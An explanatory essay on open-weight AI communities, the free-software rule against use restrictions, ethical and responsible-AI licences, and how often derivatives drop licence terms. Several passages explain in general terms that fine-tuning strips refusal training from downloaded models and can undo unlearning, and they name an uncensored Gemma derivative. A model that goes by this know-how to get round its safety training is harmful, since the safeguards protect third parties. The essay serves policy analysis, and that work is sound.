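# Open-source AI communities and safety norms: why volunteer developers may put freedom of access before preventing harm

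## What are open-source AI communities, and what can their members control?

Open-source AI communities are the volunteers, hobbyists and loosely organised groups who build, modify and share AI software and models that anyone may download. They grew out of two older programming traditions, free software and open source. Both release software under licences that let anyone use, study, change and share it. Free software advocates defend these permissions as users' rights, while open-source supporters usually defend them on practical grounds. Both traditions developed around ordinary programs, long before hobbyists could download AI systems that write working attack code.

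Many safety researchers consider the permanent spread of such systems a risk, but hobbyists tend to see it differently. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. They found little worry about misuse and strong support for the freedom to alter models at will. Whether that means putting access before preventing harm depends partly on what volunteers can do about harm, which is largely a technical matter.

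### Models, weights and refusals

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer works through huge quantities of text or images and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve. Training a leading model from scratch costs so much that only a few large companies do it. But the finished weights are just a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

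Anyone who has the file can also change the model. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular task. This costs far less than the original training. Models made by fine-tuning, by blending two models or by compressing one are called derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million published models, traced 146 derivatives back to a single language model from IBM.

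Companies also train their models to refuse requests that they judge harmful. This refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can remove it. Hobbyists who publish a derivative without refusals usually call it an uncensored model. Researchers have had limited success in finding sturdier protections. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo "unlearning" techniques, which aim to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. Keeping harmful topics out of the training data from the start seems to hold up better, but only the original developer can do that.

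### Open source and open weights

The term "open source" fits AI models less well than it fits conventional programs. A programmer can use a program's source code to understand and rebuild it. Someone who has only a model's weights can run and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it or find out what data it was trained on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, therefore asks for detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. A model released with its weights but without that information counts as open-weight, not open source.

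By this standard, most of what people call open-source AI is not open source. None of the sixteen notable releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the definition requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines download records from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% by 2025.

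Members of r/LocalLLaMA disagree about how much this matters. Lee and colleagues describe "purists", who hold to a strict definition (though not always the same one), and "pragmatists", who welcome any release they can use. The pragmatists have a point about preventing harm, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and strip out its refusals. Missing data mostly hampers people who want to inspect a model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without the withheld materials, users may be unable to audit or secure what they have downloaded.

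### Who takes part

Hobbyists are the most visible group. On r/LocalLLaMA, they say they run models at home for privacy, to save money, to experiment, or because a commercial service changed without notice and broke their work. An active core contributes a disproportionate share of the forum's opinions, since at least half of the 5,647 people in the sampled threads commented only once.

A few volunteer groups have trained models from scratch. Two examples in Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) are EleutherAI, a decentralised collective that published its language models along with the training data, and BigScience, a research community of more than 1,000 people that built the multilingual model BLOOM. Far more people work on models that companies have already trained. Some fine-tune these models, while others repackage them, mainly by quantizing, which means storing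 each weight less precisely so that the file is small enough for a home computer. Longpre and colleagues found that three accounts specialising in repackaging accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

The companies that publish weights include Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and, since December 2026, Amazon with its Ergo model. Hosting platforms store the files and let others find them. Hugging Face hosts models of all kinds, GitHub hosts mainly code, and Civitai hosts image models. Hugging Face grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

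It is hard to say how much of this is volunteer work. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, calculated that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. But an unaffiliated account may still belong to someone who earns money from it, and many of r/LocalLLaMA's members sell customised models or installation services. The figures also show only who published a model, not who paid to train it. About 200 models account for half of all downloads, while roughly half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each.

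Nobody directs the members of these communities. One r/LocalLLaMA member shared a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but lacked the computing power to make larger versions, so other members donated theirs, trained the larger versions and released them in compressed formats. A project can grow this way without a manager or a budget, but this also means no one can decide for the group that a model should stay unpublished.

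### From a company's release to a home computer

Google's Gemma 4 12B, a language model with about 12 billion weights, shows how control over a model passes from one group to another. At first, Google had all the control. It chose the training data, trained the model to refuse some requests, and could have kept the weights on its own servers, as the makers of closed models do. People who use a closed model send their requests to the company that runs it, which can monitor the requests, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model.

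Developers can choose an option between a closed model and a free download, such as giving the weights only to approved applicants. These restrictions have a poor record of containing models. Solaiman notes that recipients can pass the file on, and that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering it as a hosted service. She still considers such restrictions worthwhile because they make access somewhat harder.

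Once Google had published the weights, the hosting platform could still take down a page or make visitors accept conditions before a download. Google kept little control beyond its licence. Some companies include rules in their licences. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes how Meta released its Llama models under terms that included an acceptable use policy. But a licence works only if someone discovers the breach and acts on it.

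A volunteer, igorls, then released *gemma-4-12B-it-heretic-GGUF*, a derivative of Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed, repackaged for home computers. igorls could have kept the altered model private, and the platform could have declined to host it, but another volunteer could still have altered and shared Google's original file. Anyone who repackages a model also has a chance to check it before passing it on, though Lee and colleagues found that compressed models often circulated without any standard evaluation against the originals.

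In the last step, a hobbyist downloads the file and opens it in a program such as Ollama, which runs models on a person's own hardware (Clyburn, 2026, *The state of open source AI models in 2025*). A closely related build from igorls takes up 7 gigabytes, less than many video games. The requests and answers then stay on the hobbyist's machine, so Google, the volunteer and the platform don't see them. Only the user and whoever might notice the effects can prevent a harmful use.

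### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

If Google regretted the release, it could delete its page and publish a safer version, but existing copies would remain. Their owners could pass them on and ignore any update. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer needs control over access to monitor use, ban users, repair the model later or withdraw it, and that publication permanently ends this control.

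Scale makes the problem worse. Constellation Research, citing a Hugging Face report, reported 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by the summer of 2026, with about 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba could not plausibly review them all, let alone track how people use them.

The same permanence is a large part of the appeal. As AISI acknowledges, no provider can alter or discontinue a model stored on the user's own disk, and private data can stay on site. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA also argued that companies that publish weights make it harder to legislate against AI later, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once the models are released.

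Not everyone who downloads a large model has the hardware to run it. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below the overall leader on a general index of ability, while the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. But limited hardware delays people's access to more capable models more than it prevents it. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the leading systems within a year.

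### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, and somewhat further behind in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier. The lags also don't account for models that companies have built but not released.

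| Measure | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The evidence that the gap is closing is mixed. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. But Barry later used a different measure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and got a figure near the top of that range. In general ability, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for early 2026, up from an estimate of about three months the previous October.

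Even if the lag stays constant, however, open-weight models become more capable as the frontier advances. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A shorter lag gives defenders less time and brings volunteers' derivatives closer to abilities that companies were still guarding a few months earlier.

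Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Four explanations for a preference for access

Why might volunteers favour access all the same? Four explanations are plausible, and Lee and colleagues' material contains traces of each.

Some volunteers may oppose restrictions on principle. Free software has a rule, freedom 0, that anyone may run a program for any purpose, and a person who accepts it will object to restrictions in themselves. Members of r/LocalLLaMA called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic" and wanted to set their own standards. Someone with this conviction should oppose even a restriction that prevents obvious harm and has no practical drawbacks. If volunteers readily make exceptions in such cases, principle alone cannot explain their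 opposition to other restrictions.

Some volunteers may put access first because they think they can't control misuse, even if they care a good deal about harm. Forum members argued that there will always be bad actors, whatever models are available. The path of Gemma 4 12B supports this argument somewhat, since each person along it had less control than the one before. But developers do have control before publication, and volunteers who sincerely believe they are powerless afterward should use it, for instance by leaving out a dangerous feature. Professionals are also divided over whether developers are responsible for misuse. Solaiman cites a finding that only about half of language processing researchers think developers should bear responsibility for the misuse of systems they have released.

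A third possibility is that volunteers have weighed the consequences and expect open access to do more good than harm. Forum members predicted, for example, that removing models from trusted sites would push people towards unsafe copies from unknown sources. This judgement should change with the facts, especially the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The hundredth uncensored copy of an old model adds very little harm, but a volunteer who reasons from consequences should be willing to hold back the first release of a much more capable model, which might add a lot.

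Incentives may influence people whatever they believe. On r/LocalLLaMA, people who share useful models and tools receive thanks, attention and sometimes customers. If rewards drive behaviour, safety work should increase when somebody pays or gives credit for it, even if nobody's opinions change. Interviews are a poor way to test this, because few people will say that they published a model to get attention.

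One person may have several of these reasons at once. For example, a volunteer who thinks restrictions are useless will naturally also expect them to do more harm than good. Lee and colleagues' study can show that all of these reasons circulate, but not how common each one is, because one researcher coded the comments, the sample favoured busy threads, and the discussions end in January 2025. Download records show what people published but not why, and they omit every model that someone built and decided not to share, so restraint is much harder to detect than release. The most informative cases are those in which a developer knew they could prevent a harm with little effort and left some account of the decision.

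## Where does the rule against restricting use come from?

Volunteers who oppose restrictions on principle often appeal to a rule from the free software movement. Richard Stallman started that movement in 1983 with the GNU Project, an effort to build an operating system that its users could copy and change. Two years later he founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) to support it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have:

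- freedom 0, to run the program as they wish, for any purpose
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it
- freedom 2, to pass on copies
- freedom 3, to pass on their changed versions

Around 1990 the list had only three freedoms, numbered from 1. The freedom to run the program was added later, when it became clear that it needed to be mentioned. It was considered more basic than the rest, so it was put first and called freedom 0 to avoid renumbering the others.

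The GNU Project insists on all four freedoms because it wants users to control their own computing. If users don't control a program, its developer does, and so gains power over everyone who depends on it. The user's purpose is therefore the one that counts, and people who pass a program on can't impose theirs on those who receive it.

The rule limits only what a licence may forbid. Programmers can still decide what to build and whether to publish it. The GNU Project does not object to changes that a programmer keeps private. It also accepts a program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs, because users can remove the code that does this and share the result.

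### How open source adopted the rule

The open source version of the rule came from Debian, a volunteer project that assembles separate programs into a complete operating system. Its members needed a test for which programs to include. Bruce Perens drafted one, the other developers refined it by email for a month, and Debian (1997) adopted it as policy. Guideline 5 rules out licences that discriminate against any person or group, and Guideline 6 rules out those that forbid use in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. Perens later removed the references to Debian, and the text became the Open Source Definition.

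The Open Source Initiative gives a commercial reason for the rule about fields of use, one that has little to do with harm. It explains in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) that the main aim was to stop licences from shutting out businesses, which it wanted to attract.

Perens (1999) also considers moral restrictions in *The Open Source Definition*. He describes a licence from the University of California, Berkeley, that barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. He thought the sentiment laudable during apartheid, but the ban outlasted apartheid, and anyone who built on the software had to keep including it in their own licence. He also wanted abortion clinics and anti-abortion groups to be equally free to use a program, since such disputes "belong on the floor of Congress, not in software licenses". He left it to criminal law to deal with criminal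 uses.

Other early developers remember making the same choice. In *Problems with Restrictions*, the Linux advocate maddog recalls that they debated moral conditions more than 25 years ago and decided against them. A reader's comment by sombragris (2016), in *Apache and the JSON license*, quotes Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, as saying in 2001 that he wanted its software to be free for any use, even in "baby mulching machines or atomic bombs".

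### Stallman's reasons

In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), Stallman argues, among other things, that a licence forbidding torture would not work, because developers can enforce licences only through the state, and states often condone torture by their own security forces. He notes that courts have dismissed suits by victims of US torture on grounds of national security, and he expects a developer's suit would fail too. Bans on private activities would be hard to enforce for a different reason. Free software licences rely mainly on copyright, and Stallman doubts that copyright can support conditions on use. He wouldn't want it to, because publishers could then dictate what readers do with the information in a book.

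This argument proves less than it seems to, because free software advocates rely on licence terms themselves. The main example is copyleft, which obliges anyone who passes a program on to give recipients the same freedoms. *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*, a defence of licences with moral conditions, argues that copyleft depends on the same mix of possible enforcement and voluntary compliance as moral conditions do. A company with cautious lawyers may obey a ban that a torturing state will ignore.

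Even if bans were enforceable, somebody would have to decide what counts as harm. Stallman mentions a licence proposed by the animal rights group PETA, which would have forbidden using software to cause pain to animals with a spinal column. He supports medical experiments on animals. He also opposes bans on military use, since he condemns wars of aggression but not fighting back. Many readers will disagree with him, and he thinks such disagreement is why developers shouldn't settle these questions for their users. He compares a use restriction to selling a pen with conditions on what the buyer may write. Someone could use a pen to order the torture of a dissident, but he doesn't think the seller should have the power to prevent that.

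Stallman also expects restrictions to backfire by driving users to proprietary software. *Ethical Licenses Talking Points* answers that losing unethical users is the aim. This works only if most of the people who leave are unethical, but ethical users also bear the burden of checking licences.

Stallman's essay combines principle with two of the other explanations for favouring access, lack of control and expected consequences. Volunteers who cite freedom 0 could have any of these in mind. Someone persuaded mainly by the practical arguments might accept a restriction that worked, but someone persuaded by the pen analogy would not. Stallman still leaves room for restraint, saying that developers can choose not to write features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of.

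### A program with conflicting bans

Most programs are built from many smaller ones, so restrictions add up. A record-keeping program for people who work with animals, for example, might have four components. The database's licence forbids military use, and the search tool's forbids commercial use. The chart tool's licence forbids use in experiments that hurt animals, and the report tool's author, who supports such experiments, forbids using it to campaign against them.

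| User | Database | Search tool | Chart tool | Report tool | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army veterinary hospital | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private vet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| University lab testing a vaccine on mice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Charity opposed to animal experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| School rabbit club | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

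Each ban excludes one of the five users, but together they exclude four. The developers who wrote the chart and report tools hold opposite views, yet anyone who wants the whole program must obey both of their bans.

Stallman points out that a user's system may involve hundreds of components. If each of 200 components independently excluded a random 1% of users, only about 13% of people could use the whole system (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). But this assumes that every ban is different. If all 200 developers adopted the same list of forbidden uses, the system would exclude no more people than a single component does, and users would have only one list to read. His argument against use restrictions is therefore much stronger when developers each write their own bans than when they share a standard.

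### "Good, not Evil"

The dispute over the JSON licence concerns one developer's attempt to put a moral condition on the use of his software. Douglas Crockford popularised JSON, a simple text format for exchanging data between programs. In 2002 he released software for it under a standard permissive licence with one extra sentence, which SPDX's *JSON License* reproduces: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The blog gramblingsofagal quotes a talk in which Crockford said that the war on terror had just begun and he felt he should do his part. Fontana, in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, couldn't tell whether the sentence was a joke, a political statement or both.

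Software distributors took it seriously. In 2010 a Debian contributor asked Crockford about it, and he replied, "If you cannot tolerate the license, then do not use the software." Another contributor complained on the Debian mailing list (2010) that the wording was too vague for people to tell whether they were breaking the licence. According to a later message on the Debian mailing list (2013), the project's package checker by then automatically flagged the sentence as a serious problem. The GNU Project classes the licence as nonfree in *Various Licenses and Comments about Them*, acknowledging that the restriction might be unenforceable but declining to assume so.

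The sentence created work for many people. Google's code-hosting site reportedly stopped accepting projects that used the licence, and Android's developers appear to have rewritten the JSON code from scratch. IBM asked for separate terms, so Crockford gave the company and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use one of his programs for evil. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open source projects, had accepted the licence for years. Fontana reports that the foundation banned it in 2016, after a member complained that it was hindering adoption of Apache's software. Some existing projects had several months to replace code covered by the licence.

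In 2022 stleary, who maintained the JSON library for Java, replaced its licence with a public domain notice. According to the GitHub note on the change, Crockford had asked for this. Some users still wanted a more formal licence, because Japanese law doesn't define the public domain.

Crockford had conceded in 2012 that the sentence was "not effective at all", though it stated his intention. He was responding to a talk about how the Syrian government used open source software to track down its opponents. The people who changed their plans because of his licence were distributors, developers and company lawyers, who read licences carefully. This supports Stallman's view that such conditions cause a lot of trouble and prevent little misuse. But it is weak evidence against restrictions in general, because "evil" is such a vague condition. A ban on a specific act would at least be clearer to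 users.

### Encryption and the idea that code is speech

Many programmers came to distrust restrictions because of a conflict with the US government over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that criminals and hostile states would use it to hide their communications. Critics replied that ordinary people needed privacy too, and that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere.

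Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators examined whether he had broken the export rules, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. While the case was open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. People could legally send the book overseas and scan the code back into a computer, because the rules required a licence to export the code on a disk but not in print. This inconsistency made the rules look like censorship.

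Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995. He argued that programmers communicate ideas in source code, so requiring a licence to publish it violated freedom of speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules on published source code in 2000, before the rehearing.

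The free software and open source definitions both let a licence mention export rules but not make obeying them a condition of use. For example, the GNU Project rejected the original licence of Squeak, a programming system, because it required users in every country to obey US export law.

### How the rule became part of an identity

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman did fieldwork among Debian developers and described in *Coding Freedom* (2013) how they came to hold these principles. Developers learned a good deal of law because they had to choose licences and argue about them. Disputes over encryption, and later over software for unlocking DVDs, encouraged them to think of code as speech. In Coleman's account, programmers developed this idea over time, and few had thought of their work that way before. Debian also taught its principles directly by testing applicants on its social contract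 and guidelines before admitting them.

Christopher Kelty, another anthropologist, put more emphasis on what programmers do together. In *Two Bits* (2008), he called them a "recursive public", meaning a group that maintains the tools, networks and legal arrangements that allow it to exist. Its members may see a use restriction as a threat to the system they all depend on, even if they dislike the use it forbids. Kelty also observed that free software and open source supporters give different reasons for much the same practices. This helps explain how the same rule could be justified morally in one tradition and commercially in the other.

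Both anthropologists wrote before hobbyists began sharing today's AI models, so their accounts may not fit these newer communities. People can join r/LocalLLaMA without studying any guidelines, and many come to save money or protect their privacy. They may have picked up the language of software freedom without the training that Debian gave its members.

### Which reasons apply to trained models?

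The argument about users' control applies most directly. In a 2023 message on a GNU mailing list, the writer, apparently Stallman, tentatively concluded that models need free licences because models help control how a system behaves. Hall (2026) reports in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* that the FSF is also concerned about who would control such switches and whether users would have any say.

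Under the free software rules, a company can train a model to refuse some requests without violating freedom 0, because such a model resembles a program that rejects some inputs. Volunteers may likewise remove the refusals and share the uncensored model, and a licence that forbade this would violate their freedom.

Full control is harder to achieve with models, though. Free software users need the source code, which the GNU Project defines as the form developers prefer for making changes. For a model, this could include the training data. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) contains a proposal, later withdrawn by its author, to treat models without their original training data or program as failing the guidelines. According to Debian's discussion of the proposal, early free software developers could write useful programs on their own, whereas volunteers today can't easily train large models.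 They depend on companies for the models as well as for permission to use them.

Doubts about enforcement are at least as strong for models, since only the user sees what happens on a home computer. The question of who should decide which uses to forbid also remains. According to Slashdot (2026), the FSF said in April 2026 that responsible AI licences, which forbid listed harmful uses, are nonfree and unethical. Slashdot also reported the FSF's earlier objection that Meta was using its Llama 3.1 licence to claim powers that belong to elected governments.

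But leaving elected governments to deal with harm works only if they have passed suitable laws and can enforce them. Perens could point to criminal law that already covered the abuses he discussed, while a new model may enable harms that legislators haven't considered. The victims may also be people who never used the model, and users' right to control their own computing doesn't settle what they may do to others.

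The encryption precedent fits model weights less well. Bernstein's case relied on programmers reading source code and exchanging ideas in it. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, so calling them speech requires a different argument. Conflicting licences are also less of a burden, because a hobbyist usually runs one model at a time. A model blended from others may inherit several licences, but rarely hundreds.

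Stallman's advice to choose features carefully is harder to follow with a model. A programmer can leave out a function, but the skills that help a model repair code also help it write attacks. Volunteers who adapt a finished model can't choose its original training data either. They can still decide not to publish their version, since freedom 0 doesn't require them to release it.

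## Can a licence forbid harmful uses and still count as open?

Under Freedom 0, a worried developer can either publish for everyone or not publish. Since 2019 some developers have tried a third option, licences that let people share code or models but forbid harmful uses. The free software and open source definitions both exclude such licences. Supporters of these licences think the definitions should change, or that preventing harm matters more than meeting them.

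### The Hippocratic Licence

In September 2019 the writer Shanley Kane revealed that Chef, which sold software for managing servers, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Human rights groups had condemned the agency for separating children from their parents at the Mexican border. In protest, Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, deleted open source tools he had written to work with the company's software, and systems that relied on them broke. As Ehmke (2020) recounts in *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source*, GitHub restored the code under Chef's name within hours. Vargo's licence didn't let him stop people from using existing copies. But the protest worked, since Chef later agreed not to renew the contract, according to It's FOSS's *The Great Open Source Divide*.

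Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer and activist, concluded that developers had too little power over the use of their work. Within days she published the Hippocratic Licence, a standard permissive licence with an added ban on using the software for activities that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of underprivileged people. She soon changed the ban to cover violations of the United Nations Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. TidyBlocks, a small project, announced in *First Do No Harm* (2019) that it had adopted this version.

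Ehmke also founded the Ethical Source movement, which holds that developers, too, should be free to decide what purposes their work serves. She tells a parable about a locksmith who opens a safe for a rich stranger without asking whose it is, and later learns that he has helped to steal plans for a superweapon. He took the job partly because he assumed another locksmith would do it if he didn't.

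The locksmith story is a good argument for turning down suspicious work, but free software principles already allow that. Unlike a locksmith, who deals with one client at a time, a developer who publishes code never meets most of its users. Ehmke therefore needs the stronger claim, which her critics rejected, that developers may set moral terms for strangers.

### Objections and replies

The Open Source Initiative announced that the Hippocratic Licence was not open source. It explains in its FAQ that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". It's FOSS quotes Ehmke's reply: "That's not a license problem. That's an Open Source™ problem." She didn't dispute that her licence broke the rules, but thought the rules were at fault.

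A draft FAQ on the licence's website, *The Hippocratic License*, argued that the licence doesn't discriminate because it restricts activities, not groups of people or fields of work. This is a reasonable answer to the rule against discriminating against groups, but an open source licence must allow use for any purpose, so a ban on particular activities still breaks the rules.

Perens raised more practical objections in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The "Hippocratic License" Can't Work* (2019). He pointed out that people disagree about harm, and that the ancient Hippocratic Oath prohibited helping with abortions. He also thought the original wording would forbid even a just war, because the losers would count as underprivileged. Like Stallman, he doubted that copyright could support such terms, and added that many offenders are governments beyond its reach. He offered to help Ehmke campaign for better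 laws instead.

In *Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?* (Hunter, 2020), Ehmke replied that Perens was talking about grey areas, whereas she cared about extremes, and that the Universal Declaration sets a standard everyone has agreed on. The new wording deals with Perens's point about underprivileged groups. But people who accept the declaration can still disagree about whether a particular border policy violates it, and a dispute over border policy prompted the licence.

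The licence also needed a way to settle such disagreements. Version 2.0 let a developer notify a user of an alleged violation, allow up to 90 days for a response, and then end the licence. *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* (2020) criticised the licence for not explaining who would judge the allegation. Ehmke preferred arbitration to the courts, where she thought corporations had every advantage over volunteers.

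Some companies considered the terms too risky to accept. Kevin Fleming of Bloomberg said that banks could never promise to avoid everything the UN would class as a human rights violation. Ehmke replied that she didn't want her software used by a bank that was scared to make that promise.

Plenty of developers sympathised with her. In March 2020 she and an ally, Tobie Langel, ran for the Open Source Initiative's board. They lost, but 35% of voting members supported them. Langel also polled Twitter users on adding a human rights clause to a popular open source licence. Of more than 1,200 respondents, 51% were in favour and only 15% chose the option defending freedom of use. People who answer an activist's poll are not a fair sample. The board vote is stronger evidence, because it shows that many people committed enough to join the Initiative were willing to support critics of its central rule.

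### Responsible AI Licences

AI developers adopted use restrictions on a much larger scale. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, let people use a model but forbid a list of purposes. The OpenRAIL versions otherwise let people adapt and share the model, while ResearchRAIL versions allow only research. In 2022, BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL licence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out with similar terms. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), Stable Diffusion's influence made image generators the most common type of model with such a licence.

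The lists cover acts such as harassment, deception and spreading malware. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that builds a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. Users created 308 licences in 14 months, often choosing clauses against disinformation but seldom those about warfare, injury or death. The paper also reports that popular licences forbid many of the same things, sometimes in nearly identical words, so Stallman's objection about conflicting bans has less force here.

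A ban would achieve little if a volunteer could fine-tune the model and publish the result without the ban. RAIL licences therefore work like copyleft, but pass on restrictions as well as permissions. Google's early Gemma models had their own licence, which passed on similar bans. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* quotes its requirement that anyone who shared Gemma or a derivative give recipients a copy of the agreement. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, the person sharing the model could add terms only if these didn't conflict with Google's. Someone who fine-tuned a fine-tuned model should therefore still have received the original list of forbidden uses.

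Even a short clause can be hard to apply. The licences for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion 2 both forbid using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Suppose a satirist tries to embarrass a mayor before an election by using Stable Diffusion 2 to make a picture of him asleep at a council meeting. The picture disparages him, but "otherwise harass" may mean that disparagement counts only when it amounts to harassment, and one picture probably isn't harassment.

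Stable Diffusion 2's licence also bans "verifiably false information and/or content with the purpose of harming others". If the mayor never fell asleep, this might cover a realistic picture of the mayor sleeping but not an obvious joke. A newspaper's lawyer might tell the satirist to use another model, while somebody running a smear campaign would probably ignore the licence. Meta's policy for Llama avoids some of the difficulty because it bans harassment, abuse, threats and bullying but doesn't mention disparagement.

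### How many models carry the bans?

Only a minority of models have these licences. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face in 2025. Of the nearly 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had one that restricted use and 61.5% had an ordinary open source licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, counted AI-specific licences on 19.0% of 605,367 licensed models, using data collected up to April 2025. The two shares probably differ because the teams sorted licences differently. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licences with use policies on 17.8% of the models studied, and another 3.4% were Gemma models under Google's separate policy.

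McDuff and colleagues describe adoption of restrictive licences as growing, but they also cite an earlier finding that the share of models with such licences passed 20% within 18 months of mid-2022. If that count is comparable with theirs, the share has since fallen, even if the number of restricted models has risen. The figures also don't show how many volunteers favour restrictions, because anyone who shares a derivative of Llama is supposed to keep Meta's terms even if they dislike them.

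### How often do people drop the terms?

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 pairs of original and derivative models and found that the licence label had changed in about 15% of them. This figure includes many licences that ban no uses, so it doesn't show how often volunteers dropped use restrictions. But the changes were mostly from restrictive terms towards permissive ones. Gemma's licence was most often replaced by the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which forbids any particular use.

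In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced 60,965 lineages of language models and judged 34.8% of the licence patterns in them incompatible. About a fifth of the conflicts involved a derivative that replaced an AI-specific licence with an ordinary one.

Far more licence terms disappear when programmers build models into applications. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub. Where all three had a recognisable licence, AI-specific licences carried over from model to application only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts use, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it lacked that type of licence. The team's 2025 study had found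 an even lower rate of 0.4%.

These figures probably overstate the number of breaches, because they are based only on labels. A programmer may put their own code under a permissive licence as long as they include the model's terms alongside it, and the label wouldn't show this. But other evidence suggests that few programmers include those terms. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Even when a model's publisher had supplied the proper notices, fewer than 6% of applications kept them.

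People who neglect the undemanding terms of a permissive licence are unlikely to be rejecting moral restrictions on principle. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that convenience, poor understanding of licences, platform defaults and open source norms favouring easy collaboration explain the neglect. It is therefore fairly good evidence that many volunteers don't read licences closely, but only weak evidence of a commitment to freedom 0.

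### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative approved version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which applies the four freedoms to AI, including the freedom to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". The definition allows copyleft conditions but not bans on harmful uses. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion therefore do not meet it, however much their developers disclose, and an OpenRAIL licence is not open source despite its name.

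In an early draft, the Initiative called responsible development and use "a separate conversation", which might include government regulation. It did not claim that unrestricted use is always safe, but it objected to companies calling their models open source while restricting them, a practice it calls openwashing. The dispute is partly about honest labelling, and a developer could settle that part by keeping the restrictions and dropping the words "open source".

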